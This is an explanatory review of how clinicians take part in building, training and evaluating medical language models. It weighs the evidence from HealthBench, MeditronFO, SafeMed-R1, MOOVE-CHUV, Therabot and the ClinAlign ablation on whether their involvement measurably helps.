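# Clinician-in-the-loop design for medical language models, and the evidence on whether it helps

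## Where clinicians enter the making of a medical language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it can use this ability to answer questions, summarise documents and write notes. People use these models for many medical tasks, such as drafting visit notes or suggesting what a set of symptoms might mean. Some developers adapt a general model to medicine and call the result a medical language model, but general chatbots do much of the same work. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT.

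Clinicians, meaning doctors, nurses, pharmacists, therapists and other professionals who treat patients, help to make and run medical language models. *Clinician in the loop* is the usual name for any arrangement in which they make or check decisions while a model is being built, tested or used. The name covers very different jobs, such as a surgeon spending an evening picking the better of two chatbot answers, or a nurse correcting a drafted discharge letter before it goes out. We can conclude little about one of these jobs from evidence that the other helps, so it matters where in the process each takes place.

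### How developers build a model

Developers first train a *base model* on web pages, books and code, including some medical writing, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) sorted a general collection of 627 billion tokens and classed about 4% of it, some 25 billion tokens, as clearly medical. That is more than twice their figure for PubMed, the public database of biomedical papers. Some teams then train the model further on medical text. For *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), an early example, the developers gathered 48.1 billion tokens, nearly all from 46,000 clinical guidelines, 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) surveys other collections, which include real consultations and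 clinical records.

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Developers correct much of this through *fine-tuning*, in which they take many questions paired with good answers and adjust the model until it produces similar answers. Next, people compare two answers to the same question and record which is better. Each record is a *preference label*. With enough labels, developers can train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. In the next step, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, followed these steps in order with a 32-billion-parameter model, but used a model's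 scores instead of people's preference labels. Other teams skip the reward model and score each answer against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A rubric score used as the training signal is a *rubric reward*.

After training, the *prompt* (the written instructions that accompany a request) shapes what the model does without changing the model. Developers test the model and prompt together before people use them.

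### What clinicians do at each step

In their review *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that health professionals have work to do at every one of these stages. Most of it is *design-time involvement*, which is work on tasks, data, prompts, training signals and tests before anyone relies on the model. In *use-time review*, a clinician checks, edits or rejects an individual output before it takes effect. A design-time correction reaches every later user, while use-time review protects one patient and has to be repeated for the next.

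Clinicians can first contribute when developers choose the task. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of tests for medical language models, groups medical work the way clinicians think about their day. For example, "clinical decision support" includes "supporting diagnostic decisions", which includes listing the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. Without such a classification, a developer may well pick whatever task has a convenient dataset.

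Clinicians also check the data used to make a model. For the medical model *SafeMed-R1* (2026), the developers paid 160 physicians from 14 specialties to mark question-and-answer pairs as usable or not. A pair failed if it contained a clear medical error, missed the point, or was too vague to help. Of these physicians, 47% were in their first or second year of residency. The amount of checking varies widely. Felipe and colleagues had three clinicians rate 60 of the 11.5 million texts in their collection to check the model that scored the rest. The clinicians' ratings tracked the model's well on medical relevance and less clearly on safety.

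Writing a prompt takes much less work. A clinician might instruct the model to list the findings, then the possible causes, then whatever would rule each cause out. Ding and colleagues describe such prompts, which lead a model through steps modelled on a clinician's reasoning, and note that the prompts need no new training data.

Labelling preferences takes more people. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 medical questions, each with a pair of answers that ordinary users had already compared. Three physicians independently chose the better answer in every pair, and they agreed with the users only 60 to 64% of the time. Doctors and the public evidently want somewhat different things from an answer, so it matters whose labels go into training.

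In the same project, a model drafted the rubric criteria for each question. One physician flagged wrong items, clarified ambiguous ones and identified missing ones, and a second physician audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round of review. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about inpatients, clinicians also ranked the criteria by importance and then graded the model's answers with the rubrics they had edited.

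Clinicians also design tests. Hundreds of physicians help OpenAI write realistic health scenarios and the criteria for a good response, and physicians tried its health product before release. Other projects use clinicians' judgements to check a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. The judge in *MeditronFO* (2026), an openly published set of medical models, passed such a check, but only on pairs of answers where the clinicians had been unanimous, which are presumably the easier pairs.

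Clinicians' remaining job is to review individual outputs while the model is in use. According to OpenAI, Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya, built a tool that let its clinicians ask a language model for a second opinion during a visit. The clinician read the advice and decided what to do with it. Penda also audited 100 of the tool's outputs from real visits and found none harmful. Clinicians read individual outputs in the audit too, but it counts as a test of the tool rather than review during use because it looked back at care already given.

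### How a rubric becomes a number

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, give the usual formula. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, which reflects its clinical importance, and the scorer gives a mark *s*ᵢ between 0 (not met) and 1 (met):

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ) × 100

In an invented case, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back pain. A doctor writes four criteria, and two answers come in.

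| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | 10 | met | not met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 5 | met | met |
| Asks about numbness or trouble passing urine | 4 | not met | met |
| Uses plain words | 1 | met | met |
| Score | 20 | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |

Both answers meet three of the four criteria, so only the weights make their scores differ. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained without such weights in *Health-SCORE*. Their reward adds one for each desirable criterion the answer meets, subtracts one for each undesirable one, and averages the result over the criteria. Answers A and B would both earn 0.75, so training would not favour the one with the bleeding warning. Yang and colleagues list the equal weighting among their limitations.

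Either a clinician or a model can write a rubric, and either can score with it. Commonly a clinician writes and a model scores, because a clinician's time is expensive and a test may involve many thousands of scorings. Shah and colleagues also checked whether each rubric captured what its author meant. Before writing the rubric, the clinician picked the best and worst of three to five versions of a medical note. The model then scored both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, so even clinicians who knew which note they preferred often failed to write criteria that would reliably lead a model to the same choice.

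### HealthBench

Several studies in this field measure success with HealthBench, a rubric test that OpenAI published in 2025. According to Jin and colleagues, it contains 5,000 multi-turn health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. The conversations fall into seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking context, responding under uncertainty, global health, health data tasks, response depth, and fitting the communication to the user's expertise. The criteria cover five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness, and instruction following. Some criteria describe things an answer should not do. HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult questions, is scored separately. In a comparison by Lyu and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a strong model when the test came out, scored 59.8 on the whole test and 31.6 on HealthBench Hard.

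Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets them. In HealthBench's own check on 60,896 examples, cited by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes. Teams that use rubrics for training often pick a cheaper judge. The one Lyu and colleagues chose agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 sampled judgements.

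A rubric covers only what its author thought to include. If Answer A in the table had recommended paracetamol at ten times the normal dose, it would still score 80%, because no criterion mentions the dose. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *When Rubrics Fail*. They planted a single medical error in answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar tests, then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric. A panel of twelve, mostly doctors and medical students, reviewed a sample of the errors and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error would change diagnosis or management. Yet the two answers most often received the same score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the original always scores higher, HealthBench rubrics reached 0.599. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors they caught least often. Real mistakes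 may be distributed differently from planted ones, but a high HealthBench score is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous error.

### Kappa and Kendall's tau

Clinicians disagree, and studies report how much with two statistics.

*Kappa* measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If two doctors each label 90 of 100 answers safe and the rest unsafe, random sorting in those proportions would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so if the doctors agree on 82 answers, their kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0. If each had labelled 50 answers safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 82 matches would give a kappa of 0.64. Perfect agreement gives 1. The three physicians who labelled each pair for Lyu and colleagues had a kappa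 of 0.47 and were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs.

*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree. If one clinician ranks four notes as A, B, C, D and another ranks them as A, C, B, D, they order five of the six pairs the same way and disagree about B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Shah and colleagues had two clinicians each write a rubric for the same case and compared how the two rubrics ranked ten notes. The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of their note-writing software. For the last three, which wrote better notes, it fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. They attribute the fall to nearly all the notes now being good, which left little to rank. A low tau can therefore mean that the raters judge the items differently or just that the items are much alike, and the spread of the scores helps to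 tell which.

### Four ways to study whether clinicians help

An *ablation* removes one component and keeps the rest. Developers train the same base model twice on the same questions, once with the clinicians' corrections and once without, and attribute the difference in test scores to the corrections. Lyu and colleagues compared training on model-drafted rubrics with training on physician-revised versions of the same rubrics. This is the best design for measuring what a particular piece of design-time work adds. However, if the test is scored with physician-written criteria, a model trained on such criteria may gain from familiarity with their style as well as from better medicine.

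In a *substitution study*, a model does a job that clinicians did, and researchers compare the results. For example, Shah and colleagues had a model write rubrics for cases their clinicians had already written rubrics for, then compared the rankings that the two sets produced. This design can show that a model's work resembles the clinicians' work, but not that either is right or that patients would fare the same. Shah and colleagues point out that two rubrics can rank a set of notes identically while rewarding different things in them.

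Companies mostly publish *before-and-after comparisons*, which set a model against its earlier version. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI credits its physicians' work along with better models, and reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. A new model came out during those two months, so even if the fall is real, nobody outside the company can say how much of it the physicians produced. The new model could have contributed a lot. In the software that Shah and colleagues studied, the median score stayed at 83 to 84% through four versions, then jumped to about 95% when the developers switched to newer underlying models.

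The natural way to study use-time review is a trial with separate arms, ideally with cases assigned at random. Comparing doctors alone with doctors who see the model's advice measures what the model adds to doctors. Measuring what doctors add to the model requires an arm in which the model's answer is used without review. That is hard to justify with real patients, so studies may use *vignettes*, which are short written patient cases. Vignettes also let researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and count how often they accept it, an error called *false reliance*.

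### Why the arm without clinicians usually contains some

Ablations and substitution studies both need a condition without clinicians, and in practice a language model usually takes their place. That model has still learned from clinicians, since they and medical researchers wrote much of the medical text in a base model's training data, though the collection that Felipe and colleagues filtered also includes patient forums.

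Clinicians have also directly reviewed the outputs of many stand-in models. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years, and that their feedback "directly informed model training". The company does not break this down by model, but its models are often used as stand-ins. GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics for Lyu and colleagues, and o3 wrote the model-made rubrics for Shah and colleagues.

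If a model trained with fresh clinician input does no better than one trained without it, the new clinicians added little to what earlier clinicians had already put in. The result doesn't show that a medical model could do without clinicians, and a small gap between the two models will understate clinicians' total contribution.

Even rubrics that clinicians did not write can depend on their judgement. Yang and colleagues offer their 29 reusable criteria as a cheap replacement for rubrics that physicians write question by question, but they say they distilled the 29 from the physician-written criteria in HealthBench. In the Lyu study, GPT-5.1 was shown which of the two answers the physicians preferred before it drafted any criteria, so the draft rubrics in the "without" arm already reflected the judgement of three doctors per question.

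## Developers' accounts of what clinicians did and what changed

Much of the public evidence on clinicians' work during model design comes from the developers who worked with them. A typical account says how many clinicians took part, describes their task, and reports that the model's score improved. These accounts show what kinds of mistakes clinicians notice, but are much weaker evidence of how much the clinicians' work improved the model.

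### OpenAI's physician network

By June 2026, OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example responses, an average of about 2,700 each. The network covers 60 countries, 26 specialties and 49 languages. The total had grown by about 100,000 since January, or roughly 20,000 a month, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that a physician reviews a new response every few minutes.

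The physicians judge whether a response is accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious. They point out where it misses context, sounds too confident, or should have told the person to seek care. OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics, which its researchers use to measure new models. In the June account, the physicians mainly contribute to evaluation, although in January the company had said that their feedback also went into training. Good evaluation can improve a model indirectly, because researchers can see which experiments made health answers better and keep only those. This indirect benefit is hard to quantify.

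To compare models with doctors, OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users received from May 2026, above both the physicians and the older models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs, ignored local healthcare conditions or failed to ask for information it needed.

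This is a strong result for the model, but OpenAI describes no ablation that would show what the physician network contributed. The comparison with doctors may also favor the model somewhat. The panel scored much the same qualities that OpenAI's rubrics had long measured, while the physicians who wrote answers presumably wrote as they would to a patient. A doctor who replies in four good sentences will probably score lower on completeness than a model that writes a page. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the model's lead or the length of the answers.

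The 71% fall in flagged factual problems is even harder to credit to the physicians. The model changed, and the physicians had finished most of their reviews by January, before GPT-5.3 Instant came out in March, so the "before" model already had most of their input. They added perhaps 40,000 more reviews between March and May. The new model is therefore the more likely cause of most of the fall, though the physicians' rubrics may have helped OpenAI choose and tune it.

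The measurement is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's automated monitors flag possible factual problems in live traffic, but the company doesn't report how often physicians agreed with the flags. It doesn't give the starting rate either, so the 71% fall could mean that flagged responses went from 10% to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

### MeditronFO and its panel of four

EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, describes its MeditronFO models as built "with clinicians in the room". The team published its data, prompts and code, so outsiders can check what the clinicians did.

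The team fine-tuned six existing models on 533,888 questions with answers. A little over a third of the questions came from public medical question sets. The openly available model gpt-oss-120b wrote the rest: 184,540 new questions in the style of the public ones, 129,767 based on clinical guidelines, and 24,043 vignettes. It also wrote all the answers.

Clinicians shaped this material in two main ways. Some had written deliberately tricky cases for MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians write vignettes and compare models' answers to them. The team showed gpt-oss-120b five of these cases at a time and asked it to write a new one in the same style. Separately, a panel of four clinicians, with backgrounds ranging from surgery to humanitarian response, rewrote the draft prompts after reading them and some sample questions.

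Their edits were quite specific:

- The draft told the model to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments". The panel narrowed this, because a ban on outdated treatments could backfire in places with few resources. A drug that a rich hospital has stopped using may be the one a rural clinic has on the shelf.
- The panel asked for more detail on context and on how the illness developed. The final prompts require a clear timeline and information about where the patient lives and has travelled. This matters because, for example, a fever after a trip to a malarial region calls for different tests from a fever at home.
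- The draft required questions to be evidence-based. The panel kept that requirement only for answers, which makes sense, since real patients' questions often rest on a mistaken belief.
- The team removed wording that assumed an American setting, and dropped low-quality sources from the guidelines. Drugs.com, a drug-information website, still supplies 7,216 of the 14,192 documents that remain.

An engineer who wanted safe data would naturally forbid outdated treatments, and might never learn that this was a mistake. The team ran no experiment on the clinicians' edits, but it calls their review essential and may well be right.

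What the team did measure is the combined effect of the whole training set. The largest model, Apertus-70B, went from 39.4% to 49.3% on HealthBench. Part of the gain came from longer answers, which have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. Its average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. OpenAI's scoring code includes a correction that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points for answers shorter than that:

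- before training: 39.4 − (1,250 ÷ 500 × 1.47) = 39.4 − 3.7 = 35.7
- after training: 49.3 − (3,061 ÷ 500 × 1.47) = 49.3 − 9.0 = 40.3

The correction cuts the gain from about 10 points to 4.6. It turns the gain into a loss for two of the six models, including Gemma-3-27B, which had the strongest starting point. Apertus-70B's score also fell from 63.4% to 42.9% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

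Some of the biggest HealthBench gains were in global health and in seeking context, where one might hope the panel's edits would help. But gpt-oss-120b scored 59.9% under the same grader, so a weaker model that learned to imitate its answers would probably have improved in these areas whatever the prompts contained.

In one ablation, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model and the 70-billion one again without the 24,043 vignettes. A model judge used five clinical criteria to compare each model's answers to clinicians' cases from MOOVE with those of the model it was trained from. Without the vignettes, the 8B model's win rate fell from 65.8% to 58.6%. The 95% interval for the drop was 3.1 to 11.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 70B model's win rate fell by 1.1 points, which chance could easily explain.

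The pattern on HealthBench was nearly the opposite. Without the vignettes, the 8B model did no worse and the 70B model lost 1.0 point, a small drop but larger than the 0.2-point difference between two runs of the 70B model on the full training set.

One explanation for the results on MOOVE cases is that the larger model could already handle them. Another is that the smaller model mostly learned what a MOOVE case looks like, since the test cases came from the same platform as the examples the vignettes were based on. Shorter training may also have contributed, because removing the vignettes cut the 8B model's training from 723 steps to 603. However, removing the guideline questions shortened training just as much and lowered the score by only 3.1 points, which could be chance.

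Even a clear loss would show only that vignettes help. To show that *clinicians'* vignettes help, the team would have had to replace them with ones that gpt-oss-120b wrote without clinicians' examples. Testing the panel's edits would similarly require training a model on questions generated from the unedited draft prompts. The extra training would have been quick, since training the 8B model took 51 minutes on eight processors, but the team would first have had to regenerate about 340,000 questions and answers.

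Such a test might still have missed the benefit. The team notes that its benchmarks are mostly in English and set in high-income countries, but the panel made several of its edits with other places in mind.

### The SafeMed-R1 audit

The developers of *SafeMed-R1*, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used far more clinicians on a more repetitive task. Over two months, 160 physicians reviewed 362,130 questions in Chinese, each with an answer and a written chain of reasoning, leaving 311,088. The developers report that 81% needed no edit, 16% needed revision, and at least two licensed clinicians approved every item kept.

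These figures imply a heavy workload:

- 311,088 items × 2 approvals = 622,176 approvals
- 622,176 ÷ 160 physicians = about 3,900 each
- 3,900 ÷ 60 days = 65 a day, or about 90 per working day

This is a minimum, because someone also had to read the 51,042 items that were discarded. A physician reviewing for eight hours every working day would have had about five minutes per item, and one reviewing for two hours after a shift would have had 80 seconds. In that time, the reviewer had to read a question and four or five options, then either check the answer or check the reasoning and score it on five scales. That may be long enough to spot a wrong answer in one's own specialty, but it is hardly long enough to look up a dose. Nine in ten reviewers were residents, who tend to have little spare time.

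The scores also suggest that the reviewers worked quickly. Each scale ran from 0 to 2. Among items with complete scores, 94.2% got a 1 for the structure of their reasoning and 5.8% got a 0, while 94.6% got a 1 for completeness of information and 5.4% got a 0. None of these items got a 2 on either scale, yet four out of five went through without an edit. The developers conclude that structure and completeness are where the data most need work. That may be so, but reviewers in a hurry also tend to give nearly everything the same score.

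The developers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, answer each question up to five times, and sent the 6.4% that it got wrong every time to an expert panel. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but the method selects questions on which the model and the answer key disagree, so it would miss any mistake they share.

The developers' counts are not quite consistent. They report removing 3% of items as beyond repair, but the total fell from 362,130 to 311,088, a drop of 14%. They also report that the reasoning dataset used for training had 320,710 items, more than the 311,088 left after the audit.

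They tested the model at three stages:

| Test | Starting model (Qwen3-32B) | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning (SafeMed-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese medical exams, % correct | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| MedSafety, higher is better | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| MedEthics, higher is better | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Med-Safety-Bench, lower is better | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

Fine-tuning, the stage that used the audited questions, added less than one point on the exams. The gains on MedSafety and MedEthics were much larger, but probably came more from a separate set of safety and ethics examples that the developers added at the same stage. That set covers nine safety areas and eleven ethics areas, the same numbers as the two tests. The developers seem to have built the examples and the tests to the same plan, in which case a high score partly reflects training on the kinds of problems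 tested.

None of the three models was trained on the unaudited questions, so the table can't isolate the audit's effect. A model trained on all 362,130 original items would have seen much of the same text, since most of the surviving items were unchanged. Any difference would have to come from the revised items and the 51,042 discarded ones. That difference could still exceed the 0.6 points gained on the exams, because training on the unaudited data might have made the model worse than it was at the start.

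The developers also compared SafeMed-R1 with five first- or second-year residents on 30 vignettes that each contained a medication hazard. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. The model did about as well as the residents on correctness and better on medication safety, agreement with guidelines and usefulness. Like OpenAI's panel, this compared a model with doctors. The developers left out Qwen3-32B, the starting model, which might also have beaten the residents.

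### MOOVE-CHUV

CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, asked much less of each clinician. Its 241 participants, from 22 specialties, wrote more than 3,700 vignettes and evaluated models' answers more than 12,500 times. That is an average of about 15 vignettes and 52 evaluations each, few enough to do carefully. The hospital's researchers used this material to adjust a 70-billion-parameter medical model to clinicians' preferences.

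CHUV reports that the adjusted model improved significantly on its earlier version across 11 dimensions, including safety, fairness and clarity, and performed comparably to leading commercial systems. It gives no scores and doesn't name the commercial systems. A paper by Giorgia Carra and colleagues gives a fuller account. Carra's slides for a talk, *Keeping humans in the loop* (2026), cite the paper as under review and give slightly lower counts of 231 experts and 3,394 vignettes.

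In the slides, Carra asks whether a human-in-the-loop approach is feasible, useful and needed. The project is good evidence of feasibility, since more than 200 clinicians at a working hospital took part. The improvement over the earlier version, if the paper confirms it, would be evidence that the approach is useful. Judging whether it is needed would require a comparison with the same model adjusted to preferences from another source, such as a stronger model. Neither CHUV nor Carra mentions such a comparison.

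The hospital used its clinicians' evaluations both to adjust the model and to assess it, so the improvement may mainly show that the model learned what clinicians in Lausanne like. That is useful to a hospital that wants a model suited to local practice, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that clinicians' preferences on the wider MOOVE platform were a poor guide to their own safety ratings.

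A model that does well on vignettes can still do badly on real records. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six openly available models on French patient records at the same hospital. Two were from the Meditron family, as is the hospital's adjusted model. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of one Meditron model's translations of discharge letters into English. They mostly rated the six models' summaries for patients and advice on decisions between dissatisfied and neutral.

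These models had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, so the study doesn't contradict the hospital's claims about its 70B model. Xu and colleagues left out models of that size, partly because the hospital had limited computing capacity. That limit complicates one of Carra's main arguments, that a hospital should have its own model so that patient data stay in house.

### Therabot's changes of training data

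Therabot is a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Its developers changed the source of its training conversations after early versions failed in ways that were obvious without a benchmark.

Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, described the first attempt on the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*. His team wanted data that was easy to get and might have some evidence behind it, so it trained a model on hundreds of thousands of online conversations between people discussing their mental health. When Jacobson typed that he was feeling depressed and asked what he should do, the chatbot replied, in his paraphrase, that it felt very depressed every day. The team had begun this version in 2019 and hoped the model would pick up the supportive side of these exchanges, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). But the people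 in them were often in distress themselves, and the model learned to write like them.

The team next tried psychotherapy transcripts, so that the model would learn from professionals. The Daily Beast's *The strange nervous rise of the therapist chatbot* reports that this version picked up therapists' bad habits, such as quickly blaming a user's problems on their relationship with a parent. Jacobson told the same outlet that after further work about nine in ten replies were appropriate and the rest were "weird".

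Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) attributes the chatbot's dialogue to "therapy best practices". In the trial, participants with generalised anxiety reported an average 31% fall in symptoms. Among people at risk of eating disorders, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%, significantly more than in a control group. The researchers still concluded that AI therapy critically needed clinician oversight.

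Therabot's account comes closest to a comparison of training with and without clinicians. Training on forum conversations between non-clinicians produced a bad chatbot, and so did training on transcripts of therapists at work. This suggests that clinicians are more useful when they choose or write what a model should learn than when developers just collect what they say. But the evidence is only a few remembered replies, and language models improved so much between 2019 and 2025 that a chatbot trained on the same forums in 2025 might have been less bad. The trial can't resolve this, because it compared the finished chatbot with a control group, not with either earlier version.

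### What these accounts cannot show

Developers' accounts usually begin with the number of clinicians, which is a poor guide to their influence. The four people on the MeditronFO panel edited prompts that shaped about 338,000 questions, while the 160 physicians who worked on SafeMed-R1 left most items unchanged. These figures don't measure how much either model improved, but the panel probably changed its training data more per hour of work.

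The same clinicians also often shape both the model and the test, as at OpenAI and CHUV, so the model may learn their shared mistakes without losing points for them. An outside test, using other clinicians or patients' outcomes, would be more convincing. Of these five projects, only Therabot reports a trial that measured patients' symptoms.

Developers also choose what to publish. Jacobson talks freely about the forum-trained chatbot now that a later version has done well in a trial. A team has little reason to report that its clinicians spent months on corrections that made no difference, and mentioning physicians reassures a company's users even if the physicians' work changed the model little. So the published cases probably make clinicians' involvement look more reliably useful than it is.

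## Experiments that train the same model with and without clinicians' corrections

Few teams have retrained a model without the clinicians' work to see what changed. The fullest attempt is ClinAlign, by Lyu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Ant Group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. They had physicians correct rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1. They trained a small model on the drafts, then trained the same model again from the same starting point on the corrected versions.

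### How ClinAlign worked

The small model was Qwen3-4B, which is openly available and has 4 billion parameters. The team first tried plain fine-tuning. They gave GPT-5.1 3,000 HealthBench questions, each with the physicians' criteria and a clinician's ideal answer, and had it write three answers per question that met as many criteria as possible. After training on these 9,000 answers, Qwen3-4B's score on the same questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%. Its score on 2,000 held-out questions went up and down without lasting improvement. The model had apparently memorised good answers without learning how to write them, so the team switched to reinforcement learning.

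The main experiment used the 7,034 physician-labelled questions, which GPT-5.1 had selected from 103,575 that people had asked chatbots. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 checkable criteria for each question, with instructions to focus on safety, factuality, handling of uncertainty, completeness and clarity. When physicians asked for changes, GPT-5.1 rewrote the rubric to follow their comments. The 111 physicians therefore commented on the rubrics rather than writing them, and even the corrected rubrics are probably mostly in GPT-5.1's words.

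During training, Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each question, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, marked them against the rubric. The training method, called GRPO, uses only how each answer compares with the others in its group:

signal for an answer = (its score − the average of the eight scores) ÷ the standard deviation of the eight scores

Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and answers with a negative signal less likely. If all eight answers meet a criterion, or all eight miss it, the criterion adds the same amount to every score and has no effect. So a doctor's correction matters only when it changes how the eight answers compare. Suppose a doctor adds "asks about numbness" to a rubric on back pain. A weak model that never asks about numbness in its eight answers can't learn from the new criterion, however important it is, but a stronger model that asks in two of the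 eight would learn to ask more often.

### What the corrections added

Lyu and colleagues tested each version on HealthBench, LLMEval-Med (a medical test built from health records and expert-written scenarios) and Arena-Hard (a test of difficult general requests). The last column gives the part of the total gain that appeared only after the physicians' corrections.

| Test | Untrained | Drafted rubrics | Corrected rubrics | Gain from corrections |
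|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 4.1 of 10.4 (39%) |
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 1.7 of 17.7 (10%) |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 6.9 of 6.9 (100%) |
| LLMEval-Med, understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 3.3 of 6.1 (54%) |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | none (3.6 lost) |
| Arena-Hard, general | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 4.8 of 24.7 (19%) |
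| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 4.8 of 42.1 (11%) |

The share of the improvement that came from the physicians' corrections ranged from none to all, depending on the test. The drafts accounted for most of the gain on HealthBench Hard and none of the gain on reasoning. The reasoning result looks like the best evidence for the corrections, but the team treats it cautiously and lists weak gains in reasoning among the project's limitations.

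Oddly, in the bottom row, correcting medical criteria raised the model's creative writing score by more than its HealthBench score. Perhaps the corrections made the criteria clearer in ways that help with any kind of writing, or perhaps scores drift by several points between training runs for unrelated reasons. The team reports one score per version, with no error range, so it is impossible to tell. Either way, it would be a mistake to credit all of the extra 4.1 points on HealthBench to medical knowledge.

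The safety score fell by 3.6 points after the corrections, although the paper states that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour, such as sending people to urgent care, more consistent. The paper doesn't discuss the fall. Scores on HealthBench's emergency referrals theme might support the claim, but the team doesn't break its scores down by theme.

The fall in the safety score may be due to chance, since the gap has a standard error of about two points if a fifth of LLMEval-Med's 2,996 questions are about safety. It may also be real, because the drafting instructions put safety first and doctors may have deleted generic warnings that raise scores on a safety test. The MOOVE ratings suggested that physicians' approval is a poor guide to safety, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* reports the same.

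### The drafts already held physicians' judgement

These percentages measure only the effect of the corrections. The drafts already drew on about 21,000 choices the physicians had made between answers, so the physicians may also have contributed to the drafts' 16-point gain on HealthBench Hard.

Two more training runs would have helped to settle this. In one, GPT-5.1 would draft the criteria from the ordinary users' choices, which the physicians often disagreed with. In the other, it would draft them from the question alone. If both runs did as well as the one using the published drafts, the physicians' labels added little. If both did much worse, the labels may have mattered more than the corrections, and a label takes a doctor far less time than a review.

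### Principles and cost

Physicians can't correct a rubric for every question, so Lyu and colleagues looked for advice that recurred. GPT-5.1 sorted the corrected rubrics by how urgent the question was, how much was uncertain, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 tasks it involved. Within each category, software grouped similar criteria and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, repeating this until only a few candidates remained. Physicians edited the candidates into 119 principles. For example, when a question can't be settled without an examination or a test, the answer must state this, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and point to the right clinician or test. The physicians also added a category that the model had largely missed, guidance before and after surgery, which real patients often asked about.

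For each question, GPT-5.1 finds the principles that apply (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric. Qwen3-4B trained with these rubrics on the same 7,034 questions scored 51.1 on HealthBench and 24.4 on HealthBench Hard, about the same as with rubrics that doctors had corrected one by one. The corrections therefore probably taught the model mostly general good practice rather than facts about particular drugs or diseases. On reasoning, where such facts may matter more, the model scored 42.2 with the principle-based rubrics and 46.1 with the corrected ones.

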